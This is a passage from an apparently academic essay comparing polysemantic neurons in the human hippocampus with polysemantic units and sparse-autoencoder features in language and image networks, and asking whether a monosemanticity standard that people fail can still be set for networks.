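That is only weak support for single meanings, because "actions" is a very broad meaning and the neurons also responded to other categories. The 19 neurons averaged 0.32 on a scale from 0, for a cell that responds equally to all categories, to 1, for a cell that responds to only one. The other 114 showed no clear preference among the nine categories.

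The most relevant test used words that sound the same. If neurons followed the sound, they should respond alike to "sun" and "son" and differently to "son" and "dad". The researchers found that activity in 115 neurons instead differed more between words that sounded the same than between words that sounded different but belonged to the same category. Spelling can't explain this difference, since the patients only heard the words.

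Much of a neuron's selectivity seems to depend on context. When seven patients heard the same words in random order, the average selectivity of the nine category-selective neurons tested fell from 0.34 to 0.19.

The test counts against critics who rely on words like "bank", because the brain appears to separate unrelated meanings even when they share a sound. It doesn't settle whether the brain also separates related senses, which is the harder case. To find out, researchers would have to compare the cells' responses to a live chicken and a roast one.

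### Slopes and switches

Even a cell with one peak may not respond in an all-or-none way. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a 2025 preprint, reports that concept cells respond more weakly as a picture's meaning moves away from the best example. This decline was steepest in the hippocampus. The experiment analysed cells as they fired, and when a picture made a cell respond, a computer chose new pictures according to how similar in meaning they were to that one.

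A cell that fired strongly for Aniston, less for Kudrow and hardly at all for a stranger would have a single meaning with fuzzy boundaries. The experiment also seems better suited to measuring how a cell's response declines across related stimuli than to finding a second, unrelated stimulus that excites it, because a search that starts from stimuli that already made the cell fire could miss very different ones that also do.

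Graded responses revive the possibility that cells with several triggers respond to visual features the triggers share. Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed that some neurons in the region work this way, so two actors might activate a cell because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and used a low threshold, two standard deviations above baseline, which could produce many false positives. They add that the cells responded after about 438 milliseconds, which is very late for visual processing.

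### Why the results differ

The evidence for concept cells comes largely from Quian Quiroga and his collaborators, though Bausch and colleagues provide support from another group. The evidence for polysemantic cells in the hippocampus comes mainly from the Baylor group. They worked in quite different ways, and Jamali and colleagues in another way again:

| Study | Brain area | What patients saw or heard | What counted as a response |
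|---|---|---|---|
| De Falco and colleagues | Hippocampus, amygdala and nearby cortex | About 100 pictures of people and places they knew, six times each | Firing more than five standard deviations above baseline |
| Rey and colleagues | Hippocampus and amygdala | Four stories about two people or places, 10–15 times each | A significant difference between the two people or places |
| Yan and Hayden | Hippocampus | 7,346 words of podcasts | No cut-off for single words; a model of firing across all the nouns |
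| Jamali and colleagues | Left prefrontal cortex | About 131 sentences per patient | A significant difference between one category of words and the rest |

Screening favours cells that respond strongly to familiar things. Rey and colleagues chose their people and places because a cell had already responded to them, and even so only 33 of 737 units preferred one of the pair. The experiment couldn't determine what the other 704 do. Some may be concept cells for things that weren't shown, and others may be like the cells in the podcast study, so both research groups could be right about different cells.

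The number of things a neuron responds to also depends on the threshold for counting a response. A cell that fires strongly for one person and weakly for fifty other things has one response under De Falco's rule, but many under a rule that counts every variation in firing.

Yan and Hayden also measured how evenly each neuron spread its firing across words, and found that their neurons were much less selective than simulated concept cells. A standard formula for selectivity is:

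*S* = 1 − (average firing rate)² / (average of the squared firing rates)

The selectivity index *S* is 0 for a cell that responds equally to everything and nearly 1 for a cell that fires for only one word. The neurons in the podcast study averaged 0.37. The cell for Diego Topa fired about 30 times a second when his picture appeared by itself. If a cell like that fired 5 times a second for 99 other items, its average rate would be 5.25 and its average squared rate 33.75, so *S* = 1 − 27.56/33.75, or about 0.18. By this formula, an excellent concept cell with ordinary background firing is less selective than the average neuron in the podcast study. A comparison with simulated cells therefore depends on how much background firing they have. The finding that preferred words are widely scattered doesn't have this problem.

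Natural speech also makes it harder to tell what a cell is responding to. The podcasts averaged about 2.6 words a second, or one every 0.38 seconds. De Falco and colleagues counted spikes from 0.2 to 1 second after a picture appeared. In a podcast, two more words would begin in that time. Researchers could easily mistake a cell's response to one word for a response to the next, which is usually about something else.

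Some hippocampal cells may not respond to the meanings of words at all. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, analysed recordings from ten patients listening to six podcasts and found that some neurons mainly followed the sound of the speech. A neuron that fired for loud syllables would seem to favour unrelated words, though it would carry one simple meaning, loudness.

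Overlapping words, sound and badly separated neurons could all make cells look polysemantic. They explain less well why a cell's preferred words were more scattered than random words, because a mixture of these effects should look random. The excess scatter is therefore the strongest part of Yan and Hayden's case, and the finding that most needs replication by another group.

Yan and Hayden suggest that cells lie on a continuum from those dedicated to one concept to those shared by several, and that isolated pictures favour dedicated cells while fast-moving speech favours shared ones. They don't claim to have refuted the existence of concept cells. Their suggestion is plausible, but comparing different cells in different patients can't confirm it.

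### A recording that could decide

A decisive experiment would record the same neurons during both kinds of task. Researchers would use pictures to find a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston, then have the patient listen to stories that mention her, her co-stars and many unrelated things. If the cell fired only for Aniston and her associates, it would be hard to maintain that natural speech makes cells polysemantic. If it also fired for unrelated things, and did so again the next day, the cell's apparent selectivity in the picture task would seem to result from the choice of pictures.

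Testing whether a cell has a second meaning would take many items. Suppose the second meaning covers one in every 200 things a person knows. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, researchers would need about 600 randomly chosen items (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing each item ten times, for one second each time, would take 100 minutes without a break, while De Falco's sessions lasted about half an hour. The researchers would also have to record from the same cell throughout, and the signal from a wire can change between sessions.

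Patients should rate how closely the items are related before anyone looks at the cell's responses, so that nobody can invent a connection afterwards. The items should include words with related senses, each in a sentence that makes the sense clear. A cell that fired for "chicken" as both the animal and the meat, but not for ducks or roast beef, would be the best evidence so far that the brain treats two senses as one thing. The analysis should use only cells that the software can separate cleanly from their neighbours.

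### From cells to concepts

Even this experiment would show only what some cells in the hippocampus do, and there is good reason to doubt that those cells are concepts. Surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. He could no longer form new memories of events. But as Arruda and Quian Quiroga recount, he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge and meaning, with slight problems that researchers later attributed to damage outside the region.

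H.M. kept most of his concepts after surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobes, which suggests that the concept cells there are not the symbols with which people think. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe the cells as pointers that link the elements of an experience and lead to details stored elsewhere. On that account, neither the Aniston neuron nor a polysemantic neuron beside it is good evidence about whether human concepts have single meanings, as Fodor's symbols do, or several.

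The anterior temporal lobe, which is further forward, seems to matter more for concepts than the medial temporal lobe. People with semantic dementia, which damages this region, gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, while their memory for events is relatively well preserved. Researchers have few recordings of single neurons there. Recent work has found cells at its tip that are much like concept cells and respond sooner than those in the medial temporal lobe, but it is too early to say whether each has one meaning.

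A concept may also depend on a pattern across many cells. Yan and Hayden found that single neurons changed their preferences between stories, but nouns that evoked similar activity across the whole group in one story tended to do so in another. The correlation was modest, about 0.21, compared with almost exactly zero for unrelated words. If meaning lies in such patterns, a cell can take part in several of them without making any of them ambiguous, just as sharing a letter with "bird" doesn't make "table" ambiguous. Conversely, one cell could fire only for live chickens and another only for roast ones, and a person could still have a single concept that used both.

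## How network units handle words with several senses and graded categories

In a network, unlike in a human brain, researchers can record every neuron at once, feed in thousands of sentences that differ in one chosen respect, and switch off any group of neurons to see what changes. They can therefore test directly whether network units fail to have single meanings in the way human concepts do. A unit that responded to "chicken" in both senses, or more strongly to robins than to penguins, would have a human parallel, but one that responded to both lipstick and wild boars would not.

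### Same word or same meaning?

A neuron that fires for both lenders and riversides might store two concepts, or it might respond to the word "bank" whatever it means. Ait Hou and Hwa separated these possibilities with four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "Bank" as a lender in both sentences | "Bank" as a lender, then as a riverside |
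| **Different word** | "Car", then "automobile" | "Car", then "river" |

They took 407 nouns and verbs from texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. For each word, they chose two senses that were far apart in the WordNet database, with at least five sentences for each sense. They ran the sentences through nine language models, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and recorded the neurons' activations at the chosen word. Their main measure of overlap was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation patterns are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

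Overlap was highest when the sentences shared both word and meaning, and lowest when they shared neither. In between, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning, and this was true of all nine models. Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of the difference as a ratio:

R = (overlap with only the word shared − overlap with only the meaning shared) / (overlap with both shared − overlap with neither)

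In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average overlap was 0.117 with only the word shared and 0.076 with only the meaning shared, a difference of 0.041. The reported ratio of this difference to the whole range, from neither shared to both, is 0.45, so the range is 0.041 / 0.45 ≈ 0.09. Overlap is low even when both are shared, presumably because the rest of the sentence also affects the neurons.

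If the effects of a shared word and a shared meaning simply add up, a ratio of 0.45 means that the word is responsible for nearly three quarters of the range, not 45%. Suppose a shared word adds *w* to the overlap and a shared meaning adds *m*. Then R = (*w* − *m*) / (*w* + *m*), and the word's share is (1 + R) / 2. Ait Hou and Hwa found that any departure from additivity was smaller than 0.04, but even that would be large compared with a range of 0.09.

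The ratio falls as a sentence passes through a model's layers. In GPT-2 it dropped from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which lowered the word's share from about 87% to about 65%. The ratio stayed above zero in every layer of every model.

One reason to expect some of this gap is that few synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so the pairs that supposedly share a meaning may match less completely than the pairs that share a word. The models are also old. The most recent are from the LLaMA-2 family, released in 2023, and a stronger model might separate senses earlier or more fully.

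### Switching neurons off

Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its average activation differs between a word's two senses by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if the difference is less than half a standard deviation. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were selective for a typical word. To see what each group does, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with average values and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model gives the actual text a lower probability. The results for 53 words were:

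| Neurons switched off | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Chosen at random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for sense B clearly matter for sense B and hardly at all for sense A. The result for sense A is less convincing, because switching off random neurons changed the perplexity slightly more, in the opposite direction. But another measure supports the same conclusion. GPT-2 originally favoured words that fit the right sense 73% of the time. This fell by eight percentage points without the selective neurons and by less than one point without the sense-blind ones.

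Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that much of what researchers count as polysemanticity is a response to a word's form, and that a neuron which responds to the form "bank" has not compressed two concepts into one unit. They accept that such a neuron may be useful before the model resolves the word's meaning. Something similar happens in people when both meanings of "bugs" are briefly active.

Their own correction suggests a more modest conclusion, because adjusting the standard scores for word form removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that had it. This is a low estimate, since the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word, but it leaves most of the polysemantic neurons unexplained.

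### One starting point for "rock"

The fall in the ratio reflects the way these models work. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, begins with one fixed list of numbers for each word or word fragment, wherever it occurs. A step called attention then mixes in information from the rest of the text:

output for word *i* = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ **v**ⱼ

Here **v**ⱼ is a list of numbers calculated from word *j*. The weights *a*ᵢⱼ are never negative, add up to 1, and are larger for words that matter more to word *i*. After many layers, "bank" in a sentence about loans has a different list from "bank" in a sentence about fishing.

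Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that this procedure amounts to a new theory of polysemy. It combines two ideas that theorists have usually treated as rivals: that a polysemous word has a core meaning which context modifies, and that its uses are spread over a region of a continuous space. In a transformer, the fixed list serves as the core, and attention moves it to a different point for each use. Grindrod doesn't claim that people do the same. He assumes only that language models interpret sentences, or at least that they are a useful model of something that does, and shows one way interpretation could work.

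The theory has an odd consequence for homonyms, because a transformer treats them just like polysemous words. In the language model BERT, the words closest to the starting list of numbers for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk". The model therefore starts with a single representation somewhere between geology and music, and context has to move it toward one or the other. Most of the evidence about people suggests separate entries for unrelated meanings, so the transformer seems to differ from human speakers here in a way that helps critics of monosemantic units.

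But the starting list for "rock" is a pattern over hundreds of numbers, and a monosemantic unit can be a direction within such a pattern. The list could be roughly **g** + **m**, where **g** is a direction for geology and **m** is one for music, with one meaning for each direction. Grindrod mentions an experiment consistent with this, in which a simple classifier could tell from a single word's list whether the word was ambiguous. That would be difficult if the list held only a blurred average of the meanings. But the experiment used an older kind of word list, and nobody had yet repeated it with the lists inside transformers.

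### Can features tell the senses apart?

If clean directions exist, a sparse autoencoder should find them. Ait Hou and Hwa also tested this, in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Depending on the layer, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with 128,000 features did no better than one with 32,000.

One GPT-2 feature failed to distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". The feature was automatically labeled as responding to adjectives and adverbs that intensify descriptions of sound or scale, yet it fired on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa count it as a feature for word form, which seems doubtful because a feature that fires for 232 words can't identify any one of them. The feature is better evidence that automatic labels can be badly wrong.

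In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features distinguish a word's meanings, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning, as when "space" refers to a gap between someone's teeth and to an open area in the jungle. In the other half, the meaning differs, as when "space" refers to the gap between the teeth and to where an astronaut walks. For each sentence, they found the feature that was most active at the word. A good autoencoder should give the same top feature when the meaning is the same and a different one when it changes.

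Some features distinguished a word's senses convincingly. Minegishi and colleagues checked which next words each feature made more likely. For "space" in the astronaut's sense, the top feature's leading continuations included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" meaning a gap, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", though "shuttle" came sixth on that list as well. The results for "ball" were weaker. When it meant a dance, the feature's top continuations were "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics". Minegishi and colleagues connect another continuation, "park", with a social gathering, but "ballpark" fits the pattern better. The feature seems to track the spelling of "ball", much as Ait Hou and Hwa would predict.

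Accuracy on the test rose with the size of the autoencoder up to about 64 features per dimension of the layer, or roughly 49,000 features for GPT-2, and then levelled off. This may be why Ait Hou and Hwa saw no improvement between 32,000 and 128,000 features. Newer types of autoencoder were designed to rebuild the activations more accurately with fewer active features. They do, but they did worse on the test than the ordinary type, so success at that goal is apparently a poor guide to how well the features capture meaning.

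Minegishi and colleagues also report that deeper layers and the attention step are better at giving different meanings different features. They base this on specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. But an autoencoder whose top feature was picked at random from 25,000 would score nearly 100% on specificity, because the same feature would almost never come up twice. It would also fail almost every same-meaning pair. The attention step did poorly on the measure that takes both kinds of pair into account, so its features may change whenever the sentence changes, even if the word's meaning stays the same.

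Neither test isolates closely related senses, where critics have the best human precedent. Ait Hou and Hwa chose distant senses, and the pairs that Minegishi and colleagues used mix distant senses with close ones. A test of whether networks share units between related senses in particular would need sentences about, for example, live lambs and roast lamb, matched for how similar their contexts are.

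### Five descriptions for one unit

Most automated methods give each unit one description, which assumes that it has one meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method without that assumption. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. The unit is probably monosemantic if the five descriptions are alike, and probably polysemantic if they differ.

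Five descriptions of one neuron in GPT-2 XL suggested that it responded to more than one thing, although an earlier label had marked it as possibly monosemantic. The descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before nouns. Another unit's five descriptions were nearly all about units of time.

To check the descriptions, the researchers generated texts to fit each one and compared them with ordinary texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more strongly than an ordinary one, so chance would give 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives only one description. The comparison is not quite fair, because picking the best of five raises the score. Even descriptions of other neurons reached 0.65 this way.

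The averages are more informative. The five descriptions averaged 0.65. If the best scored 0.85, the other four must have averaged (5 × 0.65 − 0.85) / 4 = 0.60. The same calculation for descriptions taken from other neurons gives 0.49. The four extra descriptions therefore seem to capture part of what makes these neurons fire, as we would expect if the neurons have several meanings.

For sparse autoencoder features in a smaller GPT-2 model, the best description scored only 0.57 and the other four averaged about 0.50. Extra descriptions of a feature with one meaning should add nothing, so the low scores of the other four could be a sign that these features are monosemantic, but even the best descriptions were poor. The scoring formula may partly explain this, because it gives no credit for ties, which could be frequent since features are inactive on most text. In one set of features, from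 Google's Gemma Scope, the five descriptions were more alike than in any other set, which suggests that each feature has a single meaning, yet they predicted the features' activity badly.

The method also fixes the number of groups at five, so it can't show how many meanings a unit has. It gives a degree of similarity, which may be more sensible to measure, given how much dictionaries disagree about how many senses a word has. In the only human check, one member of the team labelled the groups for just six units without seeing the computer's descriptions, and the resulting ratings of polysemanticity agreed well with the automatic scores.

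### The busiest features are the least clear

Averages over thousands of features can hide a problem if some features contribute much more activation than others. To account for this, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which reports tests of more than 600 autoencoders, ranks features by dominance, meaning a feature's average share of all the activation on an input. In a typical autoencoder, the ten features that fire most often make up 7.8% of the total activation, although there may be tens of thousands of features.

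A language model wrote an explanation of each feature. A second model then saw the explanation and three passages, on which the feature was weakly, moderately and strongly active, and had to rank the passages by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap is small but statistically robust, and it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. In one common type of autoencoder, the gap was much larger: the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter scored 69.9%.

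The researchers call this hidden polysemanticity. A low score could also mean that a feature has a single meaning that is hard to put into words. They therefore trained 210 autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and needed no explanations. The dominant features were again less likely to respond to only one concept, which supports their interpretation.

The researchers also found the reverse fault, in which one meaning is spread over several features. Two features in an autoencoder for the model Pythia-160M have similar effects on the model's output. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they are rarely active together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations usually made the same test word more likely. If a network stored the idea of colour like this, it might have one feature for colour in some grammatical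 settings and another elsewhere. A researcher who switched off one would wrongly think that the model no longer represented colour.

Human meanings generally seem to be spread over multiple units. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* compared features with HowNet, a database in which experts describe words using basic meanings called sememes. Sememes are supposed to be the simplest parts of human concepts, so they should be the most likely to have a unit each, but only about 1% did. In all three models tested, most sememes needed a combination of more than six units, and those that applied to more things tended to need more.

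Combinations score higher than single units partly because of the method, since a search for the best combination should rarely do worse than the best single unit. The researchers showed that combinations drawn from a wider span of layers did not score higher, which rules out one way the search could inflate the results. The finding that so few sememes had a unit of their own doesn't depend on the search for combinations.

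This failure differs from polysemanticity. A unit that covers one sixth of a sememe might have a clear meaning that is narrower than any the experts listed. In the same study, units that were easier to distinguish also tended to have clearer meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of model, dataset and type of autoencoder. Those units could be good monosemantic units and still match human concepts poorly.

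### Typical birds and typical furniture

Senses are only half of the comparison. A network might also reproduce human judgements of typicality, even if it handles senses differently.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised ratings from two of Rosch's classic studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 language models. A standard algorithm grouped the items by the similarity of the lists of numbers that the models use to represent them, and the groups resembled the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged about 0.45 for the models' starting lists and about 0.55 for the lists at their best layer.

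For typicality, however, the rank correlation between most models' scores and human ratings was below 0.2. A model might place both robins and bats near "bird" without placing robins much nearer. By contrast, Rosch and Mervis's simple counts of attributes had correlations with typicality above 0.8. BERT and similar models, which read a whole sentence at once and don't generate text, did somewhat better than much larger models that generate text, but their correlations were still modest.

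This evidence that networks lack typicality is weaker than it looks. The published correlations use the starting lists, before context has any effect, and a model might represent robins as typical birds only in later layers. The test also measures distances between whole lists, so it could miss a single direction, among hundreds, that closely tracked typicality. But ambiguity doesn't explain the poor match, since Shani and colleagues found few polysemous words in the data.

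They also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. Their measure adds the number of bits needed to specify an item's group to the spread of items within the groups:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

The measure uses distances between points in a model's own space, and the grouping algorithm works by making those same distances small. Human categories would therefore be at a disadvantage whether or not people preserve more nuance.

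None of this shows how strongly a single unit responds to good and bad examples of a category. One could test this directly by measuring a bird unit's activations on sentences about robins, chickens, penguins and bats, and comparing them with people's ratings of how typical each animal is as a bird.

### Landmarks and regions

Image networks offer some evidence of how a graded concept could be stored. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. The features did not fit the usual account of nearly independent directions very well. Features used for the same task were more alike than that account predicts, and the activations within one image formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud.

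Fel and colleagues suggest that the network locates each part of an image relative to landmarks they call archetypes. A patch of fur might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The idea follows naturally from the attention step, whose weights are never negative and add up to 1, so its output lies between the lists it mixes. The network runs attention several times in parallel and adds the results. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, and its strength would be closeness to that landmark.

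The usual view of a feature as a direction sets no limit on how far an activation can go towards "rabbit", but on Fel and colleagues' account it can go only as far as the landmark. This resembles prototype theory, and Fel and colleagues connect it with the conceptual spaces of the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. However, a prototype sits in the middle of its category, while these landmarks are the corners of the region that the network uses, so an archetypal rabbit might be an extreme rabbit rather than an average one. Fel and colleagues offer the account as a hypothesis and did not compare it with human ratings of typicality.

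A related proposal explains why a graded concept could look like several separate units. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single directions with small groups of directions that switch on together. A group's total strength shows whether its concept is present, and the balance among its directions shows which variety of the concept is present. An ordinary autoencoder had one feature for a rabbit's face, while a group represented the face as a small region with the eyes in one part and the nose in another. Most of the concepts they found took up two to four dimensions.

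They also re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are among the best-known clean neurons. Each detector responds to curves at one orientation, but all of them appear to read from one continuous arrangement of curves. An observer could count a dozen monosemantic units or one concept that varies smoothly. This is close to Trott and Bergen's idea that a sense is a region with variation inside it. It also gives some support to the charge that the demand for monosemantic units is undefined, because if the network itself varies smoothly, the number of separate units depends partly on the tool used to find them.

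### Angels among the birds

Human categories also form hierarchies, in which a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested whether autoencoder features do too. They trained six types of autoencoder on three image networks. For most types, they treated one feature as broader than another if it was nearly always active when the other was. They then used 500,000 further images to check whether the features behaved like broad and narrow categories.

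The groups often made sense. One autoencoder had a broad feature for birds, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below chickens. Angels were also grouped under birds, probably because of the wings. But the hierarchies were mostly only two levels deep, and the activations were inconsistent. When a picture shows a tennis racket, the broad feature for tennis should be active along with the narrow one for rackets. In the known problem of absorption, the narrow feature is active but the broad one is not. Grandien and colleagues identified a milder form in which both are active, but the broad feature gets weaker as the narrow one gets stronger.

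Absorption could reverse human typicality rankings. Suppose a network has separate features for robins and for birds, but none for an obscure wader. The robin feature might suppress the bird feature, which would then respond more strongly to the wader than to the robin, whereas people would rate the robin as the more typical bird. This experiment didn't collect human typicality ratings, so the reversal is only a possibility, but it is one reason to be careful about treating a feature's activation as a measure of typicality.

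The same study contains the clearest case of a network inheriting an ambiguity from English. The network, CLIP, had learned from pictures and their captions, and one feature for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look very different, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that CLIP grouped the pictures because they shared a word. A language model can usually separate two senses of a word by the words around it, but a short caption may contain too few of them.

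### Which failures are human?

The failures differ in how closely they resemble anything in people:

| What some network units do | Closest human case | How similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a word before its sense is clear | Both meanings of "bugs" are briefly active | Quite similar |
| Divide up a concept that varies smoothly | Senses and categories with variation inside them | Similar in structure |
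| Group swimming with billiards | The English word "pool" | Like the word, unlike the concepts |
| Respond to a narrow category without the broad one | A car seat is a chair but not furniture | Similar on the surface |
| Respond to quantities, opinions and "a" or "an" | No ordinary word or concept | Different |
| Split one meaning according to grammar | No clear case | Different |
| Respond everywhere except on an object | No ordinary word | Different |

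The last row comes from DINOv2. Many of the features that helped it classify an image were active everywhere in the image except on the object being classified. Such a feature has a definite use and a short description, but it would be strange to have a word for it. This supports Freiesleben's suggestion that networks learn useful concepts that people lack, but it is unrelated to vague or ambiguous human concepts.

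The "pool" feature is harder to classify. Critics call the demand for monosemantic units unrealistic because human language can lead a network to combine unrelated meanings in one unit, and this feature is an example. But people who use the word "pool" for both swimming and billiards don't confuse the two, and the evidence on homonyms suggests that they store the meanings separately. The unit is supposed to represent what is in a picture, but it also reflects an accident of English vocabulary.

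The car seat is also a weaker parallel than it seems, because the human error follows typicality and the autoencoder's error need not. People hesitate to call a car seat furniture because it is so unlike typical furniture. An autoencoder may leave the broad feature inactive even for a perfectly typical example, because its training rewards it for keeping few features active.

Network neurons that mix quantities with opinions have one possible human counterpart in the hippocampal cells that Yan and Hayden recorded. But people can have clear concepts without any single cell having a clear meaning. The closest human parallels to networks are in how a whole layer handles a word and how a concept can fill a region. The psychology of word senses and categories offers no precedent for a single unit that combines unrelated things.

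## Whether a standard that people fail may still be set for networks

Even if the critics are right that at least some human concepts combine several meanings, it would take a further argument to show that researchers should stop asking for single-meaning units in networks. Whether human failure matters depends on what the standard is for. For example, hardly anyone can multiply two four-digit numbers in their head, but a pocket calculator that couldn't do it would be faulty.

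### A forecast, a measure or a condition of trust

Some researchers use the demand for monosemantic units as a forecast. They expect that taking a network apart in the right way will reveal parts with one meaning each. Human failure to meet the standard is relevant evidence, because brains and networks both have to represent many things with a limited number of parts. If Yan and Hayden are right about neurons in the hippocampus, we would have some reason to expect mixed neurons in networks even before looking inside one. But researchers have looked inside networks, and their measurements count for much more than an analogy with the brain.

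The demand can also be used to measure how well a method works. The rater in *Towards Monosemanticity* found features clearer than neurons, and that comparison would hold even if nothing deserved a perfect score. Engineers likewise rate engines by the share of heat they turn into work, though no engine can convert all of it.

People's failure to meet a standard affects a measure only when their judgements supply the right answers. The Senseval annotators agreed with each other about 72% of the time, so a unit that matched one of them perfectly would score about 72% against the other. A researcher who expected 100% would be blaming the unit for a disagreement between people. The measure is still useful if its scores are compared with the annotators' rate of agreement.

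Finally, the demand can be a condition of trust, as in the proposal to check a complete list of a network's features for danger before relying on it. We can't infer from human failure whether a network with unclear units is safe. A critic who argues that networks should be excused from the test because people fail it needs another premise, such as that it is wrong to require more of a machine than of a person who does the same job. Philosophers have debated this premise mainly in connection with the related demand that algorithms be transparent.

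### Judges are opaque too

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that many proposals hold algorithms to a double standard. In 2018, for example, a committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions, which is more than anyone asks of a judge. The committee accepted that this requirement might delay the use of neural networks.

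The reasons judges give need not reveal how they reached a decision. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that publicity about a case affects judges and jurors similarly, even when they try to be impartial. A judge may also settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. A judge's explanation of how much weight each factor received does not reveal the process in the brain that assigned those weights.

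Zerilli and colleagues draw on Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If someone wonders why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, a good explanation is that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A catalogue of her brain states would be useless to them. Zerilli and colleagues think that people and machines alike should explain their decisions at roughly the level of beliefs and desires. A car insurer's algorithm, for example, could tell customers that they would have paid the lowest rate if 10% or less of their driving had been at night.

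A customer who receives this explanation has no use for a list of units, whether each has one meaning or several. But the argument concerns what people are owed when a machine decides something about them. Interpretability researchers more often want to find faults before anyone relies on the machine, and Mary's kind of explanation may not help with that. Draft guidance on European data protection law, which the paper quotes, similarly treats complex technical explanations as generally irrelevant to the public but recommends them where experts need them to check how a system works.

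Zerilli and colleagues, the best-known opponents of a double standard for people and machines, do not think one is always wrong. In their view, the strictness of a standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They also accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They therefore don't hold that machines should always be excused from a standard that people fail.

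### Pig-snails and monkeys

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) suggests that people might set unfair standards without noticing because of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Psychologists made this mistake when they tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, then attributed the difference in results to intelligence.

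Buckner sees the same habit in complaints that networks are impossible to interpret. Researchers at Google altered pictures to increase activity inside an image network and got strange hybrids, such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", that look nothing like the ideas people find in their own minds. Other researchers used a similar method on a neuron in a live monkey and got pictures that were just as strange. People can't see by introspection what excites one of their neurons, so it is unfair to compare such pictures with what introspection shows them.

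Introspection is also unreliable. In choice blindness experiments, people choose one of several options, and after a distraction the experimenter hands them a different one. Most people readily explain why they chose the option they were handed, often without noticing the switch. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the demand that algorithms be explainable to a similar illusion, in which people mistakenly believe that they understand how other people make decisions.

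Buckner's remedy for judging networks against an idealized picture of people is to compare like with like. This seems to help critics of the demand for monosemantic units, since the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars may look bad only in comparison with tidy human concepts that don't exist. But critics who compare a network unit with an English word aren't comparing like with like either, and Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of networks than of people. The paper's advice against aiming for complete transparency is for researchers who want to model human thought. They should expect a network that copies a human mind to copy its untidiness, but most people who inspect networks for safety aren't trying to model human thought.

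### Reasons to ask more of a network

Defenders of a double standard point to cases in which explaining a system's behavior by its beliefs is accurate but not very useful. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after an automatic system pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. One could say the system believed the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief, but one has to examine its design to see that its reliance on a single sensor needed fixing.

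Explanations that sound human can also be false. Buckner describes a program that played the video game *Frogger* and justified its moves with remarks that researchers had collected from human players. People preferred these remarks to the program's own confidence values, although the remarks had no causal link to its choices and the values were closer to the real cause.

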